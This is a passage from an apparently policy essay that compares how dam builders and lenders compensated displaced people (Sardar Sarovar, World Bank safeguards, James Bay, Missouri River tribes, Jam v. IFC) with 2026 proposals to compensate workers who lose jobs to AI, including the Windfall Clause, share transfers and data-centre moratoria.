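The dam could rise to 90 metres immediately because the committee had recorded on 6 January 1999 that the states' arrangements for the remaining families up to that level were adequate. Down To Earth's *You've got a verdict* (2000) reported that the court relied on this approval. Yet according to the majority's own judgment, Madhya Pradesh had not completed the legal acquisition of land in six of the 33 villages likely to be affected at 90 metres, and had developed only five of ten resettlement sites. The judges referred to "considerable slackness" in finding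 and buying land.

The movement disputed the committee's approval in its petition for a review of the judgment. According to Narmada Bachao Andolan (2000), Madhya Pradesh acknowledged that 228 families at the 90-metre level were entitled to farmland in the state, but had none ready to give them. Officials had shown families stony, sandy and hilly government land and promised to make it cultivable once the families had chosen it, but they refused. The water would reach them in July 2001, so under the tribunal's rule the land should have been available in July 2000.

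The petition also described how little checking had gone into the approval. Two months after the committee met, an official of the Control Authority asked Madhya Pradesh in writing for the location of the 1,973 hectares it had reported. The state replied that it had never said this land could go to the families affected at 85 or 90 metres. In Maharashtra, the government counted 220 families still to resettle at that level, while the movement said faulty surveys had left out thousands of people.

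The petition gives one side's account, and the number of uncounted people in Maharashtra is hard to verify. The evidence about farmland is stronger because most of it comes from the state's own sworn statements and letters. It supports the movement's legal complaint that the court had turned a "condition precedent into a condition subsequent". The tribunal had required land to be provided before flooding, but the court allowed construction to go ahead and expected the land to follow.

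The movement wanted someone else to do the certifying. It proposed that the three complaints authorities approve each stage in their own states, and that the National Human Rights Commission give the final clearance. This would have been a limited improvement, because the complaints authorities borrowed their staff from the same state governments, as the movement acknowledged.

### Why the court refused to stop the work

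The majority had a serious reason for letting construction continue. "Putting the project on hold is no solution", they wrote, because it would encourage a state that failed to resettle people to keep failing. Madhya Pradesh stood to gain little from the dam except electricity, and had asked for a lower wall with less flooding, so a halt would do it little harm. It would do much more harm to Gujarat and Rajasthan, including to people in two desert districts of Rajasthan who, in summer, received drinking water by tanker once every four days.

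The tribunal's design was flawed because holding back a step works only if the party that suffers from the delay can end it by doing what it promised. Gujarat wanted the water and had to pay for resettlement, and it offered families much more than Madhya Pradesh did. The judges noted that the vast majority of displaced families from Madhya Pradesh had chosen to move to Gujarat. But Gujarat had no power to buy farms in Madhya Pradesh for the families who wanted to stay there. The gains that the 2017 survey found in Gujarat, where the incentive was right, fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because Gujarat also faced protests, a court case and a damning independent review for the World Bank in 1992.

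Instead of halting construction, the court proposed to order slow states to meet their obligations by a deadline. Such an order can work if governments obey it, but if they miss the deadline, the dam will already be higher. The movement returned to court in March 2005. According to the Centre for Policy Research's *Narmada Bachao Andolan v Union of India & Ors*, the petitioners argued that the states had not carried out the directions of 2000, and asked the court to stop construction until everyone affected at 110 metres had resettled. The height in dispute had risen by 20 metres in less than five years.

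Hemadri and colleagues criticise the general practice of resettling people while construction goes on, which they write has led in India to "ad hoc, piecemeal and minimalistic rehabilitation". Their objection is convincing where resettlement and construction merely happen at the same time. A rule that resettlement must be finished before each stage of construction is stricter, but at Sardar Sarovar it turned into the weaker practice because the people who certified each stage accepted resettlement plans in place of completed resettlement.

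### Four ways to time a payment from AI

The AI proposals of 2026 differ as much in timing as in size. Some would provide most of the money before the harm, while others would provide none beforehand and depend entirely on the model's *q*.

| Form of payment | Share handed over before the harm | How it could fail later | Closest proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares transferred now | All the shares, at an uncertain value | The shares fall, or the holder doesn't pass on the proceeds | OpenAI's offer of shares, Sanders's bill |
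| Money in escrow | The whole deposit | The deposit is too small, or people dispute who qualifies | None of the main proposals |
| Tax that starts at a set trigger | None | Legislators repeal the tax, or the trigger misses the harm | Anthropic's unemployment thresholds, which start benefits rather than a tax |
| Share of future profits | None | The company breaks the contract, shifts its profits or never earns enough | Windfall Clause |

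Once a company has transferred shares, the payment no longer depends on its good faith, because it can't easily take them back. But a public fund still has to pay people. If there is a 50% chance each year that Congress approves a payout from Sanders's fund, people would receive on average half of what the fund could pay them, even though the companies have transferred all the shares they owed.

In escrow, a third party holds money and releases it only when agreed conditions are met. The World Bank's resettlement rules allow a borrower to use escrow in exceptional cases, for instance when two families claim the same field. The borrower deposits the compensation with interest and takes the land, and the money stays in the account until the dispute ends. The payer has to give up control of the money before the harm, but the people harmed can receive it later. A fund for AI losses could therefore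 collect money now, pay people when they lose work, and return any money not needed by an agreed year.

The deposits could be large and still not be enough. A deposit equal to 5% of the roughly $94 billion in shares that Anthropic sold at its stock market listing would come to $4.7 billion, or $470 for each of 10 million people who lost their jobs. Anthropic did pledge $200 million in 2026, but according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (2026), that money will pay for trials and evaluations of promising public policies. The research may well improve a later compensation programme, but none of the money is set aside for the people who will need one.

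A tax with a trigger puts nothing aside either. If Congress passes it now, the tax starts automatically when, say, unemployment reaches 10%, and *q* is the probability that no later Congress has repealed it by then. If Congress waits for the trigger before it legislates, the money will come much later. Amodei (2026) writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could go from a toy to a "country of geniuses" in the several years that Congress can take to act. The companies that would owe the tax would also be much richer by then, and better able to lobby against it.

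### Whether a company would keep a pledge made early

The Windfall Clause is the clearest example of a promise made long before payment is due. O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to sign before any of them has a serious prospect of enormous profits, when signing costs little because each company thinks it will probably never have to pay.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, asked whether companies would want to back out of such a clause as they learned who was ahead. They modeled a race in which each company can go faster by taking less care, and a disaster destroys everybody's gains. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. It makes the race safer by narrowing the gap between winning and losing, which gives companies less reason to cut corners.

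An example with invented values shows the size of the effect. Suppose each company considers a rival's victory 80% as bad as a disaster, and the leader's advantage is 0.2 on the model's scale, where 1 is what a company gives up to be completely safe. Without a clause, the leader takes only enough care for a 25% chance of avoiding disaster. If all the companies have signed a clause pledging half the prize to good causes, and they regard a dollar given away as worth 80 cents, the chance rises to 45%. The leader's expected gain rises from 0.25 to about 0.41 of the prize, and each rival's from 0.05 to about 0.23, so no company wants to withdraw.

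Bova and colleagues found that this was usually so and concluded that early pledges are credible, but their result covers only the period before anyone has won. They acknowledge that a company that has received the windfall might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings and break its pledge. By then it no longer needs its rivals to be careful, and it is in the same position as an authority whose reservoir is full. The model therefore gives good reason to expect companies to sign, but much weaker reason to expect the winner to pay.

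### Whether anyone would hold back AI until people are paid

Governments could also hold back a step in AI development, as the tribunal held back the flooding of villages. Many politicians and companies proposed slowing or controlling AI in 2026, but nearly all of them wanted the conditions to concern safety:

- Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists the risks that he would have developers test for: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. Anthropic proposed capital accounts and wage insurance at the same time, but in a separate framework.
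- The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, covers risk oversight, transparency, independent evaluation and reporting, according to the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.
- The lawmakers behind three state laws on AI safety argued for pacing in September because of the risk of catastrophe, in a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026).

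The exception is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress had passed laws on several subjects. These laws would have to require a safety review of AI products before release and make sure that the gains from AI benefit workers, including by "ensuring the wealth generated by those companies is shared" with the American people. The delay would hurt the companies, and they could end much of it by dropping their opposition to such laws, so the pressure would fall roughly where it should.

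The bill is still weaker than the tribunal's rule. It would lift the moratorium when Congress passed a law about sharing, before anybody had received a payment. That is like letting a dam authority fill the reservoir as soon as the state passes a resettlement act. The moratorium would also end all at once, when Congress passed a law expressly terminating it, leaving nothing to hold back if a later Congress cut the payments. Existing data centres could keep running throughout. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

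A rule that worked in stages would be closer to the tribunal's. For example, a law could let a company switch on each additional gigawatt of computing capacity only after it had paid a fixed sum into a fund. None of the main proposals of 2026 does this. An official could confirm that a payment had arrived much more easily than officials at Sardar Sarovar could confirm that a family had good land. A company might respond by building abroad, which Sanders's bill is meant to prevent by banning exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

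Proposals for safety testing show how such a gate can fail. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to evaluate new models before release. The evaluators could not block a release, and if they missed a deadline the developer could go ahead anyway. A company would therefore benefit if the evaluator were understaffed. A compensation rule that let developers go ahead after a missed deadline would have the same weakness.

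### The case against paying early

Nobody knows yet who will lose from AI, or how much. Amodei admits that even those who wanted to act found it hard to design the right policies, because AI's radical effects had not yet appeared and nobody knew what form they would take. A dam authority that pays before the flooding at least knows which villages will be under water. A government that paid translators in advance might find that accountants had lost more, and it couldn't easily get the money back.

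Money paid now also can't be invested in the company. Suppose an AI company earns 25% a year on its investments and a public fund earns 5%. Over ten years, a billion dollars would grow to $9.3 billion in the company and $1.6 billion in the fund. If the company promised to hand over the whole $9.3 billion at the end, the public would on average do better to wait if the chance of receiving it was above about 17%. If the company earned only 10% a year, the billion would grow to $2.6 billion, and that chance would have to be above about 63%. These rates are illustrative, and a company that expects to earn 25% may earn nothing.

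The second objection is strong against cash but much weaker against shares. A company that issues new shares to a public fund keeps its money and can still invest it, and the fund's holding gains value as the company grows. The cost falls on existing shareholders, whose stake shrinks, and possibly on the next generation of companies, whose investors will expect the same treatment. Shares also address part of the first objection, because if AI matters less than expected, they will be worth less but fewer people will need compensation. They could be worth too little, though, if competition keeps profits low while AI replaces a great many workers.

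Insurance deals with uncertainty about who will lose, because people pay in before anyone knows and only those who suffer a loss are paid. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* estimates the cost of a version that would protect workers from disruption by AI. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* calls uncertainty about the pace and scale of job losses "no excuse" for failing to help workers today. That is right about measures such as better unemployment insurance, which are useful whatever causes a layoff, but less clearly right about a large payment designed for losses that may take another form. For such losses, there is a stronger case for taking the money or shares out of the payer's control now and deciding later who should receive them.

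## Enforcement by an outside funder: what lender safeguard policies achieved

A dam authority that owes money to the people it displaces usually needs outside funding. A lender that pays out its loan in instalments can stop paying if the authority mistreats those people, so it has leverage it can use on their behalf. Lenders set out the terms in a safeguard policy. The World Bank adopted the first one for resettlement in 1980, and other development banks, export credit agencies and commercial lenders later adopted similar rules.

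### From the lender's rule to the family in the valley

Several steps connect the Bank's rules to the couple with two hectares:

1. Bank staff check the resettlement plan before the Bank's board approves the loan.
2. The government signs a loan agreement that commits it to carry out the plan. Lawyers call such a promise a covenant.
3. The Bank pays out the loan as work proceeds. The authority should have largely finished paying and moving people before contractors clear the land.
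4. Bank staff supervise. They read reports, visit the sites and press the authority to correct what has gone wrong.
5. If that fails, the Bank can suspend payments, and later cancel whatever it has not yet paid out.
6. People who think the Bank has neglected its own rules can complain to its Inspection Panel.

The couple sign none of these agreements. The government makes its covenant with the Bank, so the Bank decides whether to enforce it, and the couple can only try to persuade the Bank or sue it. IFC, which lends to companies, works in a similar way. Its contracts require clients to meet Performance Standard 5, its rules on land and resettlement. If IFC finds that a client falls short, it can ask for a corrective action plan, according to IFC/MIGA (2025), a joint paper with the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, the World Bank Group's insurer of private investments.

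### Four decades of stricter wording

For its first thirty years the World Bank left borrowing governments to deal with the people its projects displaced. Those governments' constitutions promised "fair" or "just" compensation but rarely defined it. Anthropologists persuaded the Bank to act, partly with evidence from the Kariba dam on the Zambezi, where in 1958 the authorities moved 57,000 people to land that could not support them. Price traces what followed in *The resettlement policy paradox*, a thesis informed by her years as a resettlement specialist at the Asian Development Bank.

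| Year | Rule | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | World Bank's first policy | Borrowers must plan and pay for resettlement, with covenants in the loan agreement |
| 1990 | World Bank's revised directive | Compensation at full replacement cost before the move; resettlement as a development programme |
| 2001 | World Bank's operational policy | Covers people who lose access to parks and protected areas |
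| 2012 | IFC's current Performance Standard 5 | Covers negotiated deals backed by a threat of compulsory purchase; bans forced eviction |
| 2018 | World Bank's current standard, ESS5 | Adopts the ban on forced eviction, within a framework that lets some countries rely more on their own rules |

The central aim, to improve people's living standards or at least restore them, hardly changed. Scudder, who contributed to the 1980 policy, had wanted it to treat displaced people as beneficiaries of the project, but the Bank preferred to aim at restoration. The 1990 directive mentioned a share in the project's benefits but did not require any particular form, and Price finds that benefit-sharing has since declined to a handful of Bank projects.

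She also identifies a flaw that rewording the policy could not fix. The Bank wrote it because national laws on land and compensation were inadequate, yet relies on borrowers to carry it out largely through those same laws, and through agencies with little experience of resettlement. In Kenya, for example, the Bank entrusted part of a forest project to a forestry service that was used to driving out encroachers and had no mandate for resettlement. Some training did little to change how the service treated the Sengwer, an indigenous community who lived off the forest.

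### Two suspensions and one cancellation in India

The Upper Krishna project, in the Indian state of Karnataka, is the best evidence that a lender's pressure can work. Its two dams required the largest resettlement operation in the World Bank's history. The resettlement plan ran into trouble almost immediately, and the Bank suspended the project in 1992 and again in 1995. The Bank's evaluators later found that compensation had approached market levels. The state had begun to agree prices with families in advance, so hardly anyone needed to sue for more. Grants helped people build houses, buy land and start businesses.

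The improvement came after the suspensions, which doesn't prove that they caused it, but it is hard to see what else would have changed the state's behaviour so much. One suspension was evidently not enough. The Bank's influence was also limited to the project it was financing, which did not include Karnataka's plan to raise the dam later, a stage that would displace another 150,000 to 200,000 people.

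The Bank also put pressure on India over the Sardar Sarovar dam in the same year, without success. The independent commission of 1992, led by Bradford Morse, a former head of the United Nations Development Programme, concluded that India could not properly resettle everyone under the conditions at the time, and advised the Bank to step back. The Bank's board instead gave India until the end of March 1993 to meet a list of targets. Just before the deadline, India gave up the last $170 million of the $450 million in loans. Construction continued with Indian money, and the prime minister inaugurated the finished dam in 2017.

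The policy worked in the sense that the Bank refused to keep paying for a resettlement programme that broke its rules. But when the loan ended, the families lost the only outsider with a contractual right to insist on those rules. After that, their protection came from the tribunal's award, the Supreme Court and their own movement.

### Why the threat weakens as the money goes out

A borrower that loses a loan does not lose the whole sum, because it would have had to repay it. It loses the saving from borrowing cheaply. Let *U* be the part of the loan not yet paid out, *a* the saving on each dollar compared with the next-best source of money, and *S* the cost of finishing the resettlement properly. Ignoring delays and future loans, a threat to stop paying should work if

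*a* × *U* > *S*.

Suppose the Bank lends $200 million and proper resettlement would cost the authority another $30 million. The table gives *a* × *U* for two governments: one with few other lenders, which saves 30 cents on the dollar, and one with good credit, which saves 10 cents. The figures are illustrative.

| Share of the loan already paid out | Loss if the Bank stops: few other lenders | Loss if the Bank stops: good credit |
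|---|---|---|
| None | $60 million | $20 million |
| 50% | $30 million | $10 million |
| 80% | $12 million | $4 million |
| 95% | $3 million | $1 million |

The poorer government would spend the $30 million to keep the loan, but only during the first half of the payments. The government with good credit would never do so. India's decision in 1993 fits the second case, although pride and the politics of water surely mattered too. In practice the Bank has somewhat more leverage than the table implies, because a suspension delays construction and a government may want other loans later. After the last instalment, the Bank's only remaining legal power is to demand early repayment, a step so drastic that it plays almost no part in resettlement disputes.

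This is a poor match for what displaced people need, because the payments follow the construction schedule and livelihoods take the longest to recover. The Bank's evaluators complained in 2000 that monitoring tended to be an exercise that "enters and exits with the Bank's presence".

Bank staff also have their own reasons not to use this power while they have it. Price describes a "loan approval culture", which the Bank's former general counsel Ibrahim Shihata had already discussed as a problem in 1995. Staff earn more credit when the board approves a new loan than when an old project succeeds. A project manager who insists on another year for a proper census has to explain the delay now, but one who neglects the census will probably be working on something else when the families' incomes fall. Price also found that the Bank is reluctant to suspend or withdraw loans over resettlement.

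Some of that reluctance is reasonable, because stopping a project can hurt the people it was about to move. An earlier attempt to build Uganda's Bujagali dam collapsed after resettlement had begun, affecting about 8,700 people, some of whom had already moved. When the Bank helped revive the project, the new resettlement plan did not properly assess how the years of delay had harmed them. A lender that suspends a loan therefore needs a plan for families who are partway through a move, and the money to carry out that plan.

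### Did the Bank's involvement help?

Scudder compared the dams in his survey that had World Bank support with those that did not, and found no significant difference in how displaced people fared. But his sample, 44 dams with known outcomes and 8 successes, was too small to detect anything but a very large effect. If half of the 44 had Bank support, and resettlement succeeded at six of those and two of the others, the success rate would be three times as high with Bank support. Yet a standard statistical test would call the difference insignificant, because a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about one time in four. The Bank may also have tended to support harder cases. The comparison does show, however, that the Bank's rules did not reliably restore livelihoods.

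The Bank was slow to learn how many people its projects affected. In 2015, journalists at ICIJ estimated that 3.4 million people had lost their homes, land or part of their livelihood because of Bank projects between 2004 and 2013. That estimate would include families who received full compensation, so it is weak evidence of how many promises borrowers broke.

In March of that year, shortly before the journalists published, the World Bank (2015) admitted its failure and released three internal reports covering more than two decades of projects. The reports showed that staff often kept poor records of their supervision, or none, and did not always check that borrowers had carried out protective measures. Staff had also underestimated the risk of some projects to people living nearby. Jim Yong Kim, then the Bank's president, said the findings "caused me deep concern".

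His action plan provided for a database to track resettlement in every project, stricter accreditation of specialists, and more money and authority for safeguards staff. These measures address the missing records behind the many "don't know" ratings in the Bank's 2014 review. They do not change the payment schedule that weakens the Bank's leverage, and the announcement offered nothing to people whom earlier projects had left worse off.

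Defenders of the Bank reply that critics use the wrong comparison, because governments would have built many of these dams anyway and people would have been poorer without the Bank's rules. The Upper Krishna case supports this view. Price, who is otherwise critical, also concludes that the policy has improved outcomes over forty years, although the data are incomplete and many people, especially those without title to their land, still do not regain their old living standard.

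The defence is strongest where the government had other sources of money, as India did. It is much weaker where the dam could not have gone ahead without the Bank, because the family would then have stayed on its farm. It also lowers the standard. If the couple in the valley earned $2,000 before the dam, earn $1,100 now, and would have earned $800 had the dam been built without the Bank, the Bank has helped them but has not achieved its policy's aim.

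### What the Inspection Panel can order

The Bank set up the Inspection Panel in 1993, largely because of the protests over Sardar Sarovar, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026). Two or more people in a country where the Bank finances a project can ask the Panel to investigate harm they trace to a breach of the Bank's rules. They can write in any language and don't need to know which rule the Bank has broken.

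The World Bank Inspection Panel cannot order anyone to act. *How to File a Complaint (Request for Inspection)* describes it as a non-judicial body that judges whether the Bank, rather than the borrower, followed its policies. The Bank's board must approve an investigation before it starts. If the Panel finds a breach, the Bank managers it criticised have six weeks to write an action plan for the board to decide on. The Panel may later verify the plan, but only the Bank's part in it. It could confirm that staff urged an authority to pay the couple, but it would have no power over an authority that still refused.

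A 2016 World Bank review of the Inspection Panel's first 22 years counted 105 requests and 32 completed investigations, or about three every two years. Of the 22 resettlement cases it examined, 18 had problems with restoring livelihoods, 15 with compensation and 12 with the Bank's supervision. The investigations also changed the rules for later projects. After the Bujagali case, the Bank wrote guidance on people left in uncertainty by an abandoned project.

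In Albania, families complained that officials had demolished their homes in an area covered by a Bank coastal planning project. The project's appraisal document described an agreement with the government to suspend demolitions, but the Panel found that no such agreement existed. The Bank responded with guidance for staff on land-use planning, which may well protect other families but did not replace the demolished homes.

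The Panel also could not accept a complaint once the Bank had paid out 95% of a project's funds, by which point the Bank had almost nothing left to withhold. The World Bank's *Conclusion of the Inspection Panel Toolkit Review* (2020) extended the deadline to 15 months after the loan closes, for projects approved after the change. The extension helps people whose payments never arrive, but it would not have helped the farmers at Nangbeto in Togo, whose yields declined over many years.

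### Lenders' rules in 2026

IFC has moved closer to accepting some responsibility for harm, within narrow limits. Under the interim framework that IFC and MIGA adopted in April 2025, clients must pay to put right the damage their projects cause. IFC can press them to do so and may choose to fund supporting work such as fact-finding, training or a community programme. The two institutions state that they "are not and cannot be the guarantors" of remedies.

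They argue that if IFC paid compensation itself, clients would have less reason to pay, and IFC might avoid risky countries where people need investment. The first risk is real, though a lender could reduce it by paying the families first and recovering the money from the client. The framework runs until mid-2028, when the boards are due to consider a final policy.

IFC also loses most of its influence over a client when it sells its shares. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Fragile Remedy, Tempered Hope* (2026) reports that IFC sold its last shares in a Philippine bank in 2025, while communities affected by coal plants that the bank had financed were still seeking a remedy. IFC had adopted principles for a "responsible exit" in 2024. The Bank Information Center's *Will IFC’s Remedy Framework and Responsible Exit Principles Deliver for Communities?* calls the framework and the principles potentially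 positive, but finds no evidence yet of how they would change practice.

IFC's watchdog, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), found that IFC broke its own rules when it invested in six Cambodian microfinance lenders. Borrowers reported losing land and going hungry to repay their loans. IFC's managers argued that the rules did not cover how lenders collect debts. But IFC (2026) announced in June that its board had found "no policy noncompliance", though it had approved help for the 18 people who had complained, such as easier repayment terms.

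The CAO's head resigned the next day, according to ICIJ's *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (2026). The board then barred new complaints about microlending and suspended work on 11 existing cases. Two weeks before its decision on Cambodia, the World Bank (2026) had announced that it would merge the Inspection Panel, its mediation service and the CAO, and promised that this would not affect active or pending cases. The suspensions, which the merger did not cause, show how easily a board can take away a complaints body's work.

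There is a sensible case for the merger, because one complaints body would be simpler for villagers to deal with. At the Nachtigal dam in Cameroon, three complaints bodies from two lenders had to run one mediation together, the only such joint case since 2021, according to the World Bank Group task force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026). Critics worry more about the merged body's independence, and about deals between lenders that leave people with access to only one lender's complaints body. Two advocates object in TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026) that the Bank approved a hydropower project in Bhutan without giving local people access to the CAO, IFC's complaints body, although IFC was helping to pay for the project. The process still works in some cases. In July, IFC's board approved an action plan after the CAO investigated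 the Karot hydropower project in Pakistan.

This matters for dams because the Bank is financing large ones again. International Water Power's *World Bank approves second financing phase for Rogun hydropower project* (2026) reported on 1 July that the Bank's board had approved a second phase of money for the Rogun dam in Tajikistan. *From Nam Theun 2 to Inga 3* (2026), by the campaign group International Rivers, urges the Bank to avoid repeating past mistakes at Inga 3, a planned dam on the Congo River.

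The argument intensified after an avalanche and flood in Nepal on 26 August 2026 killed at least 1,450 people. Another 5,285 were missing in late September, including about 500 connected with Upper Trishuli-1, a $650 million hydropower project with World Bank Group funding. International Rivers' *The 2026 Nepal Tragedy and the Urgent Need to Halt High-Risk Hydropower* (2026) points out that in May 2025 an expert panel reporting to the lenders had recommended a new disaster risk assessment, which nobody had carried out. The flood concerned safety rather than resettlement, but here too the weakness was that funding did not depend on anyone following the experts' advice.

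International Rivers and 121 other groups asked the Bank to stop financing large hydropower. The Center for Global Development's *Lessons from the Nepal Dam Disaster* (2026) argues for better projects instead, because a halt would deny poor countries a valuable source of development. Past experience also weighs against a halt, because a government that builds with other money escapes the Bank's rules.

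### Who could play the lender to an AI company

The World Bank had some power over dam authorities because it had money they wanted, paid it in stages and had a written rule about the people who would lose. None of the main AI proposals of 2026 gives anyone that job. Several institutions could withhold something that AI companies need:

| Possible enforcer | What it could withhold | For how long | Why it might not |
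|---|---|---|---|
| Government that issues permits | Permission to build a data centre or connect it to the grid | Until the site opens, and again for each new site | It wants the investment, and the company can build elsewhere |
| Government as a customer | New contracts and renewals | While the contracts matter to the company | It needs the product |
| Private investors | New capital | Until the company can pay for its own growth | Compensation would reduce their returns |
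| Banks that finance data centres | Unpaid instalments of the loan | Until construction ends | They care mainly about repayment |
| Cloud providers | Computing power | Until the company has its own, or another supplier | Some own shares in AI companies and sell AI themselves |

As with a dam loan, a condition works only while the thing withheld is worth more to the company than the compensation it owes. Suppose a government buys $1 billion of AI services a year and the company keeps 20% of that as profit. The company would pay at most $200 million a year to keep the contract, which is $20 a year each for 10 million people who had lost their jobs. Permits are worth far more. If a new data centre would earn its owner $5 billion over its lifetime, a government could attach a large payment to the permit before the company preferred to build abroad.

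Investors who bought about $94 billion of Anthropic shares in November did not require a plan for people who lose work as a condition of investing. Like a lender that has paid the final instalment, they can no longer withhold the money, though they can vote or sell their shares. In early December OpenAI was still looking for $20 billion and few investors were interested, so anyone willing to invest had unusual bargaining power. Investors normally use such power to get a lower price. A public pension fund might have a reason to ask for a plan as well, since its members could be among those who lose work, but it would have to persuade other investors not to take its place without that condition.

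Cloud providers pose the most immediate threat on the list because they can withhold computing at any time, but they are also the least independent. Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic with computing and own shares in it, so any payment they enforced would reduce the value of their own investment.

Governments and investors could hold power over AI companies for longer than the Bank holds it over a dam authority. A dam authority borrows for a particular dam, and the Bank loses its power as the money is spent. An AI company that is still growing needs more land, electricity, chips and capital every year, so a government or investor that missed its chance to impose a condition in 2026 could do so in 2027. That power would fade once the company had the capacity it wanted and enough profit to pay for more, which may be when the largest number of people need compensation.

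A government would also have to write a new rule, because the existing resettlement rules are about land. If IFC lent money for a data centre in Kenya, Performance Standard 5 would protect the farmers whose fields the company took. A separate IFC standard would cover employees the company itself laid off. Neither would cover workers at a Nairobi call centre whose customers had switched to the AI running in the data centre.

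## Enforcement by the losers: contracts, laws and courts

A lender can enforce a promise only while it still has money to withhold, but people who hold a promise in their own name can go to court themselves. How much that helps them depends on four questions:

1. Is the promise written down, with an amount and a date?
2. Who can sue? Usually only the parties to a contract can, or people to whom a law gives a right.
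3. In which court? The judge needs power over the payer and independence from it.
4. What can the court order? Damages are money for the loss that a breach caused. An order of specific performance makes the payer do what it promised. An injunction forbids a step, such as closing the gates of a dam.

The couple in the valley would do badly on most of these. The resettlement plan is in writing, but the authority made its commitments to the government and the Bank, not to them. They can usually sue under national land law for a better price for their titled hectare, but often for little else. They would sue in the courts of the state that is building the dam, and the reservoir would cover their field before a judge raised the price. India's Supreme Court had the power to halt the Sardar Sarovar dam but allowed it to be built higher.

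### An agreement made while the builders could still lose

Quebec announced its James Bay hydroelectric project in April 1971 without consulting the Cree and Inuit who hunted and fished there. Nobody had promised them compensation for it, but they had a legal claim. When Quebec received most of the territory in 1912, it accepted a duty to settle the rights of the people living there, but it had never done so.

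In November 1973, Judge Albert Malouf of the Quebec Superior Court ordered the builders to stop. An appeal court suspended his order about a week later and work resumed, but the appeal took another year. During that year, neither Quebec nor the Cree could be sure whether the project would be allowed to finish. The two sides reached an agreement in principle in November 1974, days before the appeal court overturned Malouf's ruling. If the Cree had waited for the judgment, they would have bargained from a much weaker position.

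Under the final James Bay and Northern Quebec Agreement, signed on 11 November 1975, about 10,000 Cree and Inuit received C$225 million, or roughly C$22,500 per person, along with land, exclusive hunting and fishing rights over a larger area, and a guaranteed income for families who lived by hunting. In return they gave up their other claims to the territory. They were parties to the contract, so they could sue to enforce it in their own name. Parliament and the Quebec legislature passed laws to give it effect, and since 1982 Canada's constitution has protected the rights it contains.

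Even so, the Cree spent much of the next 25 years in dispute with both governments over obligations they said had gone unmet. In 2002, when Quebec wanted to divert another river, it agreed to pay the Cree at least C$3.5 billion over 50 years, and they dropped their lawsuits and consented to the new project. Quebec made both of its large commitments when it needed something from the Cree. But the Cree also had good lawyers, public sympathy and a rich country as the payer, so the case can't prove that leverage alone produced the money.

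### Money that came decades late

The tribes along the upper Missouri had no such leverage. Under a 1944 law, the US Army built a chain of dams that flooded about 350,000 acres of their reservations. It began work on the Garrison Dam in 1946, three years before Congress fixed the payment for the Three Affiliated Tribes, whose best farmland the dam would flood. Congress treated its payments to the tribes as full settlement, which left them with hardly any claim to bring to court. They lobbied instead, and Congress eventually paid more.

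| Tribe | Dam | First payment | Further award | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Affiliated Tribes | Garrison | $12.6 million (1949) | $149.2 million (1992) | 43 |
| Standing Rock Sioux | Oahe | $12.3 million (1958) | $90.6 million (1992) | 34 |
| Cheyenne River Sioux | Oahe | $10.6 million (1954) | $290.7 million (2000) | 46 |

US prices rose about sixfold between 1949 and 1992, so the first payment to the Three Affiliated Tribes was worth about $74 million in 1992 money. By that measure, they originally received about a third of what Congress eventually decided they were owed. A farmer who was 40 when the Garrison reservoir began to fill in 1953 would have been 79 when the further award came in 1992. The Cheyenne River Sioux waited even longer, because Congress postponed the deposit into their fund until 2011.

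The size of a tribe's award depended largely on the written demand that Congress had rejected in the 1940s or 1950s. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditors, suggested taking the difference between what the tribe had asked for then and what it had received, and adding decades of inflation or interest.

The Guatemalan village of Río Negro, displaced by the Chixoy dam, lost its written record of the electricity company's promises. According to survivors, two village leaders took the documents to a meeting in 1980. Both men were murdered, and nobody recovered the documents. Soldiers and civil patrols killed more than 400 people from Río Negro in 1982, and the reservoir filled the following year.

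Guatemalan courts were unlikely to help the survivors under a military government. In 2004, after the civil war, survivors occupied the dam, and the government agreed to negotiate. The two sides agreed on a $154.5 million reparations plan in April 2010, but the government did not put it into force. In January 2014 the US Congress made some military aid to Guatemala conditional on progress with the plan, and in November the president signed a decree adopting it, about 32 years after the massacres. The payments were to run for 15 years, so they depended on the budgets of later governments that had not signed the plan.

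### The villagers who won the right to sue a lender

The fishers and farmers in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* had a written standard, a solvent defendant and a court with independent judges. They lived near the Tata Mundra coal power plant in Gujarat, to which the International Finance Corporation (IFC) had lent $450 million. In 2015 they sued IFC in Washington, where it is headquartered, arguing that the plant had damaged their fishing, fields and drinking water, and that IFC had failed to enforce its own conditions.

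The lower courts dismissed the case because they believed international organisations had almost complete immunity. On 27 February 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled, by seven votes to one, that these organisations have only the same immunity as foreign governments, which people can sue over some commercial activities. Many advocates took this as the end of lenders' impunity.

The villagers still lost, because the rule on foreign governments allows such lawsuits only when they are based on commercial activity in the United States. In February 2020 the district court found that this case was based on the operation of a plant in India. An appeal court agreed in July 2021, and the Supreme Court declined in April 2022 to hear the case a second time. After seven years, no judge had decided whether IFC broke its rules, and the villagers had received nothing from the lawsuit. A call-centre worker in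 Manila who sued an American AI company would not face this obstacle, because private companies have no such immunity, but she would need a promise that she could sue over.

### The four questions put to AI promises

The AI promises differ more in who can sue than in how generous they are.

| Promise | Written? | Who can sue | Where | What a court could order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause, if a company signs | Yes, with a formula | The distributor | The courts the contract names | Damages, or payment at the judge's discretion |
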